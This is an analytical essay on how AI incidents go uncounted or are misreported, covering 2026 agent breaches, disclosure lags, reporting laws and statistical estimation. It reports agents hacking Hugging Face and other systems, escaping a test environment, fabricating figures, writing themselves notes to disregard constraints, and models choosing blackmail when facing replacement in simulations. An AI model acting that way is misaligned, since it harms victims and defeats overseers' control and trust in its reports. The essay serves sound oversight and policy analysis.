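In CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, Attorney General Bonta calls the July attack on Hugging Face "only one of 80 known incidents". Both sides have a stake in that count, because OpenAI would prefer a small one and Bonta is seeking penalties of $2,500 from each defendant for every violation he proves.

### How incidents drop out of the record

Before an incident appears in a public database, someone has to detect it, realise that an AI system was responsible, keep a record and decide to tell others. The people who run the database then have to find the report and decide that it fits their definition of an incident. If 70% of the incidents that reach each of these six steps get through it, only about 12% end up in the database.

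Hugging Face noticed and stopped the July attack on its own systems. KPBS reports that OpenAI later admitted it had not monitored its agents in ways its own researchers considered important. Monitoring costs money and can slow research, and a company can't report incidents it doesn't detect. Weak monitoring hurts the victim most, because the victim may learn about the problem late or never.

*Attribution to AI.* Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July. According to OpenAI's technical report, the company concluded on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. An outsider who knew only about the intrusion could have recorded it as ordinary hacking. Developers benefit when people blame a human user or a badly configured test instead of the model. Victims may have the opposite incentive, since being hacked by a new kind of attacker looks less careless than being hacked by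 an old one. Companies that sell protection against AI attacks also benefit when people report such attacks.

An agent can take thousands of steps before anyone notices a problem. Hugging Face's investigators recovered about 17,600 actions from five days in July. European law requires some operators to keep logs for at least six months. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) points out that the law doesn't specify which of an agent's actions to log, and that a slow attack might come to light only after the logs have been deleted. Detailed logs help safety researchers, but also anyone who sues the company.

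In September OpenAI published rules for choosing which incidents to release, giving priority to new mechanisms, meaningful changes in known behaviour and findings that challenge assumptions about safety (IT-Online, *OpenAI discloses new agent issues, sets up reporting framework*, 2026). These rules are a sensible way to inform other researchers, but they can exclude repeat cases of a familiar fault, even a common one. OpenAI acknowledges that its published incidents do not show how often such behaviour occurs (Kobie, *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents*, 2026). Disclosure can earn a company a reputation for openness, but may also bring lawsuits and lost customers.

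The AI Incident Database and a similar monitor run by the OECD rely heavily on news stories. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) note in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* that such databases contain too many sudden, dramatic events reported in English and too few slow or widespread harms. Journalists have more reason to cover a rogue agent than a chatbot that gives slightly bad advice to millions of people, because the rogue agent attracts more readers.

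Mengesha and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database for conversations in which a chatbot encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. They found 2 matching entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025. Three of the 12 described safety tests, and three were composite accounts covering many people. The number of entries therefore rose sixfold, while the number of conversations rose from 2 to somewhere between 10,014 and 110,025. One of the composite accounts drew on OpenAI's statement about its users, so much of the rise in conversations probably came from a company publishing a statistic. A developer that publishes such figures can look far more dangerous than a rival that keeps them private.

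### What developers have to report

Governments can force some incidents through the disclosure filter. The main laws differ in who must report and how quickly.

| Law | Who reports | What they report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Developers of the largest models | "Critical safety incidents" | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
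| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems, such as some used in hiring or medicine | "Serious incidents" | 15 days at most, 10 for a death, 2 for the gravest disruptions |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" | "Serious incidents" | "Without undue delay", which a code of practice turns into 2 to 15 days |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | Large developers of frontier models | Catastrophic harm, security breaches and loss of control | 72 hours |

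The wording of SB 53, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces, explains why so few of the 2026 breaches triggered a report. A critical safety incident is any of these:

1. Unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), or changes to them or theft of them, if someone is hurt or killed as a result.
2. "Harm resulting from the materialization of a catastrophic risk", where a catastrophe means more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from one incident.
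3. "Loss of control of a frontier model causing death or bodily injury".
4. A model's use of "deceptive techniques against the frontier developer" to get around its controls or monitoring, if this shows "materially increased catastrophic risk" and did not happen in a test designed to elicit it.

The attack on Hugging Face caused no reported injuries and nothing close to $1 billion in reported damage, which rules out the first three. The fourth is arguable. OpenAI was testing its agents' ability to hack, not their willingness to deceive OpenAI, so the exception for tests may not apply. But someone would still have to show that the agents deceived the company and that this made a catastrophe materially more likely. According to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026), the state said the attack did not meet the threshold. Most of the other breaches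 in 2026 also exposed data or systems without injuring anyone, so the same reasoning probably excludes them.

Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, thinks California made a mistake by choosing the narrower law. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed Wiener's earlier bill, SB 1047, in 2024. It would have required a report within 72 hours when a model acted on its own, without a user's request, in a way that demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm. That wording fits the Hugging Face attack much better, though OpenAI could still have disputed that the attack increased the risk.

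Legislators had a reason to keep SB 53 narrow, since officials might overlook the serious cases if developers had to report every agent that ignored an instruction. Ziosi and her co-authors list how to sort incident information among the decisions California still has to make. But 80 incidents at one company would not overwhelm a state agency, and near misses are often more useful than disasters because there are more of them to study.

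On 22 August, OpenAI asked California to widen the law. It proposed requiring developers to monitor models during training and testing for behaviour that might get past another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* describes this as a reversal of OpenAI's earlier opposition to the bill. Diario TI's *OpenAI pide reforzar vigilancia de modelos avanzados* calls it a change of emphasis, because OpenAI had asked for consistent rules in its August 2025 letter to Newsom without naming SB 53. The proposal would have covered the Hugging Face attack, but a developer could monitor an incident without reporting it to anyone. The proposal is also limited to behaviour that threatens confidential information, so it might not cover an agent that damaged a website but couldn't read anything private.

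The EU's AI Act defines a serious incident as one that "directly or indirectly leads to" death or serious harm to health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of duties that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. This is much broader than California's definition, since one death or serious injury is enough. The code of practice for general-purpose models also covers serious cybersecurity breaches and sets a five-day limit for reporting them. But the Act mostly excludes research and testing before release, so attacks by unreleased models may fall outside it. Article 73, which covers the reporting of serious incidents, has applied since 2 August 2026, but Pustozerova and colleagues note that most other requirements for high-risk systems will not start until December 2027 or August 2028.

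None of these laws requires the developer to tell the public about an incident. California exempts the reports from its public records law, and the California Office of Emergency Services' *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code* gives 1 January 2027 as the due date for the first annual summary. The summary must be anonymous and aggregated. If it shows no critical incidents, that would not mean 2026 was a safe year, because most of the breaches readers have read about did not count as critical incidents.

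SB 53 requires every developer of a frontier model to report incidents, but its fine of up to $1 million applies only to those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The 15 days allowed for reporting begin when the developer discovers an incident, so developers that detect fewer incidents have fewer to report.

### Dates of the 2026 breaches

The table gives the main dates for five cases. A dash marks a date that remains unclear.

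| Case | Event | Discovery | Notice to those affected | First public report | First to disclose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents attack Hugging Face | 9–13 July | Hugging Face noticed the attack; OpenAI connected it to its agents on 20 July | Victim already knew | 16 July | Hugging Face |
| Access to a Medicare portal | 18 June | — | Government told on 10 September | — | — |
| Claude models enter three organisations' systems during tests | From April | — | — | 30 July | Anthropic |
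| OpenAI agent misuses an exposed access key, then invents figures | — | 25 May | — | About 16 September | OpenAI |
| OpenAI agent leaves its test environment | 20 September | Within minutes | — | By 25 September | OpenAI |

KPBS reports that Meta also said its AI systems had hacked into places they shouldn't have. Anthropic later disclosed a fourth case. The public learned of the attack on Hugging Face from Hugging Face itself, five days before OpenAI acknowledged its part. Anthropic was the first to disclose its own cases, but it did so at least three months after the earliest breach.

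The government learned of the access to the Medicare portal 84 days after it happened, a long time for the owner of sensitive data to go without a warning. That figure combines the time the developer took to discover the access with the time it then took to report it. If the developer discovered the access on 9 September, it told the government the next day, and the failure was in its monitoring. If it knew in June, it waited nearly twelve weeks to tell the government. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) describes a similar problem with two incidents that OpenAI rated critical but did not discover or disclose until months later.

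Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception* gives discovery dates for some of the incidents OpenAI disclosed in September. OpenAI discovered one on 9 August, another on 9 July and at least two on 25 May, and published them all around 16 September, roughly 38, 69 and 114 days later. The delays differ mainly because OpenAI had been saving incidents to publish together. It has since said that it will publish sooner, even before it has fully fixed the behaviour.

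A long *disclosure lag* has several possible explanations. Engineers may need weeks to work out what an agent did. Security researchers commonly give a software maker 90 days to fix a flaw before they describe it publicly, so that criminals can't use it first. A company may also be waiting for a share sale or a vote. Readers can't tell from the lag alone which explanation applies. But these reasons for delaying publication do much less to justify delaying a private warning to the victim, who may need to change passwords or check for stolen data.

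Someone with access to OpenAI's internal dates could run a better test by comparing how quickly the company publishes incidents in which safeguards worked and incidents in which they failed, since its rules cover both. If it typically published the successes within 10 days and the failures after 70, and the failures were no harder to investigate, that would be good evidence of reporting bias. Messages in which staff discuss how publication would affect sales would be stronger evidence.

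A company can also seem to have improved more than it has, because the recent incidents that outsiders know about must have short lags. OpenAI published the incident of 20 September within five days, which looks much better than 114 days, but outsiders can't yet see any recent incidents it will publish later. Suppose a company publishes each incident between 0 and 120 days after discovery, with every delay equally likely, so that its average lag is 60 days. Of the incidents it discovered exactly 30 days ago, outsiders can see only a quarter, and those have an average lag of 15 days, which makes the company appear four times as fast as it is.

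A developer can detect an incident quickly and still respond slowly. California alleges that OpenAI noticed the agent's behaviour on 20 September within minutes, but that the training run continued for another two hours before human reviewers intervened.

### Estimating what is missing

Long lags concern incidents that eventually came out. Finding out how many never did is harder, and raw counts are a poor guide. The number of recorded incidents depends on three things:

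$$\text{recorded incidents} = \text{uses} \times \text{incidents per use} \times \text{share recorded}$$

If people use AI agents twice as much and journalists become twice as likely to report a failure, recorded incidents will quadruple even though the agents are no more dangerous. The number of recorded incidents can also fall while the danger rises if companies stop publishing reports. To separate these explanations, readers need a *denominator*, such as the number of tasks or test runs in which an incident could have happened.

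Tests by the UK's AI Security Institute provide a denominator. *Deviant Machines* (Lemieux and Abouzeid, 2026) reports that agents took 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs in late July, when the institute had deliberately given them internet access. That is 8% of runs, though the true rate for such tests could plausibly be from about 4% to 14%. The figure doesn't tell us how often agents misbehave for ordinary users, but another laboratory could repeat the test and compare results. California's figure of more than 80 losses of control has no denominator. Eighty in a thousand test runs would be alarming, while eighty in ten million would suggest that OpenAI's controls usually work.

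Outsiders can sometimes find incidents without the developer's help. *Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026) collected more than 183,420 transcripts of conversations with AI systems that people had posted on X. It searched them for *scheming*, meaning the covert pursuit of goals that the system's developers or users did not intend, and for related behaviour such as ignoring direct instructions. It found 698 incidents between October 2025 and March 2026. The monthly number of incidents grew by a factor of 4.9, while the number of posts discussing scheming grew by a factor of only 1.7, so greater interest in the subject doesn't seem to explain the whole rise. But people may also have used agents more, or given them longer tasks. The share of transcripts that contain incidents doesn't measure how often AI systems misbehave, because the search terms picked out posts about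 problems and people rarely post transcripts in which nothing went wrong.

When outsiders report an incident first, it matters whether the developer already knew about it. Lemieux and Abouzeid cite an independent laboratory's finding that agents had been probing public data providers for weaknesses as early as March, after ordinary requests for data failed. If the developer missed this, its monitoring was poor, but if it knew and its own rules called for publication, the omission would be evidence of reporting bias. A developer that regularly learns about its incidents from other people probably has many more that nobody has found.

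Biologists face the same problem when they count fish in a lake, and their solution, *capture-recapture*, can be applied to incidents. They catch some fish, mark them and release them, then catch a second batch and see what share carries a mark. For incidents, the two catches are the developer's list and a list that outsiders compile independently. If the developer lists *n*₁ incidents, the outsiders list *n*₂ and *m* appear on both, the estimated total is

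$$\hat N = \frac{n_1 n_2}{m}$$

Suppose the developer lists 40 incidents, outsiders list 30, and 12 match. The developer's list contains 12 of the outsiders' 30, or 40%. If it also contains 40% of all incidents, the total is 100. Together, the two lists contain 58 different incidents, so about 42 appear on neither. With so few matches, the estimate is rough, and the true total could plausibly be between about 65 and 130.

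The method assumes that an incident on one list is no more likely than any other to be on the second. Publicity breaks this assumption, because famous incidents are more likely than others to be on both lists. The overlap is then too large, so the estimate is too low. Suppose the true total is 200 incidents, of which 40 are famous. The developer lists half of the famous ones and an eighth of the rest, which makes 40. Outsiders list half of the famous ones and a sixteenth of the rest, which makes 30. About 11 incidents will be on both lists, and the formula will give a total of about 107, roughly half the true number.

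Estimating the two groups separately would correct the error in this example. The two lists of 20 famous incidents share 10, which gives an estimate of 40. The lists of 20 and 10 obscure incidents share about 1.25 on average, which gives an estimate of 160. In practice, one match more or less among the obscure incidents would change the result greatly.

Other errors make the estimate too high because they leave too few matches between the two lists. This happens if outsiders concentrate on incidents the developer left out, if the developer leaves out incidents that outsiders have already published, or if the lists describe an incident so differently that nobody recognises it as the same one.

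Capture-recapture also can't count incidents that outsiders had no chance of seeing. One of OpenAI's September disclosures concerned an unreleased model that wrote instructions to itself in summaries of its work, including some to disregard its normal constraints. OpenAI found 27 such summaries, and no outsider could have found any. California's two numbers, 27 and 80, can't serve as the two lists either, because OpenAI supplied both. For incidents inside a company, there is no good substitute for an inspector who can search the logs.

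### Testing for exaggeration

Issuers can also make an incident sound worse than it was. Anthropic faced this accusation after it published *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* on 13 November 2025. The company said a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude to attack about 30 organisations and had succeeded in a small number of cases. It estimated that Claude had done 80% to 90% of the tactical work, with people stepping in at only a few decision points.

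Critics' best complaint was that outsiders could not check Anthropic's account. Reports of hacking campaigns usually include *indicators of compromise*, such as the addresses of the attackers' servers, which let other organisations search their own records for the same intruders. Anthropic's report had none, as the security researcher Kevin Beaumont pointed out. It also didn't name the victims. Anthropic said it had notified them and the authorities, and it may have wanted to protect its detection methods. Those would be good reasons to withhold evidence, but readers still have to take the account largely on trust.

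The figure of 80% to 90% is also hard to interpret. An AI that carries out 900 of the 1,000 steps in an attack has done 90% of the work by one measure, but the attack might still have been impossible without the people who chose the targets, built the system that directed the AI and decided what to steal. A better measure would be how much longer the same people would have taken without the AI, or how many fewer organisations they could have attacked.

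Anthropic's first announcement of the attack said that Claude had made thousands of requests per second. The next day the company corrected this to thousands of requests, often several per second. The mistake made the attack sound far faster than it was, but one error that the company itself corrected doesn't establish a habit of exaggeration. The full report also said that Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes invented data, such as login details that didn't work. A company that only wanted to advertise its model's power would have had little reason to include these failures.

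Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Anthropic of frightening people so that governments would regulate open-source models out of existence. Five days after the report, Microsoft and Nvidia announced investments of up to $15 billion in Anthropic. That timing is weak grounds for suspicion, because companies negotiate deals of that size for weeks, and an AI company has so many important dates that coincidences are common. If a developer has a total of eight funding announcements, product launches and important votes in a year, and a critic counts any day within two weeks of one as suspicious, up to 64% of days will qualify. A fair test would involve choosing the events and the window beforehand, then checking whether the issuer's alarming reports fall inside the window more often than its reassuring ones.

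The reports of the attack on Hugging Face are much easier to believe. The victim, the developer and outside investigators had different interests, but their published accounts agree on the main events. Hugging Face had a reason to stress the attackers' skill, and OpenAI had a reason to play down the damage. The attack also shows that AI agents could carry out a long intrusion by July 2026. This makes Anthropic's earlier story more plausible, but it isn't evidence of what an older model did in 2025.

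Readers should also check whether an incident happened in real use. In one set of experiments that Lemieux and Abouzeid cite, 16 models worked in simulated companies, and some chose blackmail when they faced replacement. No real person received a threat. The results are evidence of what models may do under pressure, but it would be an exaggeration to report them as blackmail by a deployed system. The breaches of summer 2026 began as tests, and some of the models had weaker safeguards than the public versions, but the models entered real systems. An accurate report would say that the systems were real, because describing the breaches as only a test understates the harm to the victim. It would also describe the test conditions, because omitting them may overstate the risk from the product that customers use.

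### What aviation suggests about remedies

The aviation industry has decades of experience in getting people to report mistakes. Airlines have to report accidents, and independent investigators publish the causes. This system works well partly because a crash is almost impossible to hide. An AI company can lose control of an agent without anyone outside noticing, so a similar duty to report would depend much more on the company's own monitoring and on inspectors' access to its logs.

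Aviation also relies on *protected voluntary reports*. In December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain near Washington, killing all 92 people on board, after the crew misunderstood an instruction about their approach. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake at the same place and narrowly survived. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA.

The American aviation regulator responded in 1975 by starting a national system for reporting near misses. It handed the system to NASA in 1976 because pilots were more willing to confide in an organisation that couldn't punish them. NASA removes names before it shares the reports. A pilot who reports an accidental violation within ten days can usually avoid a penalty, but the protection doesn't cover crimes or accidents.

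Denmark provides clearer evidence that protection affects reporting. In 2001 it passed a law that made air traffic controllers report incidents, kept the reports confidential and protected those who filed them from punishment. Its air traffic service received 980 reports in the first year, up from 15 the year before. A rise that large reflects more reporting rather than more danger, but the law introduced the duty and the protection together, so the comparison doesn't show how much each contributed. Reporting may also have helped make flying far safer since the 1970s, but so did better aircraft, navigation and training.

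The Danish figures show why it is risky to judge AI companies by their incident counts. A developer that starts protecting its staff from blame may suddenly publish many more incidents than its rivals. If regulators and journalists treat the increase as proof that its models are worse, the other companies will learn not to report their own incidents.

Some of aviation's methods would be difficult to copy. NASA can keep a pilot anonymous because there are hundreds of thousands of pilots, but there are only a handful of frontier AI developers, so a detailed account of an incident might identify the company even without its name. Companies could also abuse the protection for voluntary reports to escape lawsuits. An AI reporting system would need to exclude serious harm and deliberate concealment, as the American aviation system excludes accidents and crimes, and should protect the engineer who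 reports a mistake more than the company that employs them. It should also record how much AI systems are used, since aviation safety statistics are informative because regulators know how many flights took off.

*Whistleblower rights* help when people inside a company know about an incident that their managers won't report. SB 53 forbids frontier developers from punishing certain employees who warn the attorney general, federal authorities or a responsible manager about a catastrophic danger or a violation of the law. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and give monthly updates to anyone who reports a problem. If an employee sues and shows that the warning contributed to their punishment, the company must prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have done the same anyway.

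But SB 53's main protections apply only to employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed this group. An engineer on another team who notices that an agent has entered a hospital's database may have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which covers violations of the law but not every danger. SB 53 itself also doesn't protect employees who tell a journalist.

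Even a safety employee might not be legally protected for disclosing an incident like the one at Hugging Face. It was not a critical safety incident, so failing to report it would not break the law, and the employee would need reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities posed a catastrophic danger. The employee would have a stronger case for protection if the company had made a materially false statement about catastrophic risk, which SB 53 prohibits. California's complaint also accuses OpenAI of discouraging employees from speaking up about safety. If that is true, a wider legal definition of an incident would add some of the missing reports, but employees would still need to believe that they could report the rest safely.
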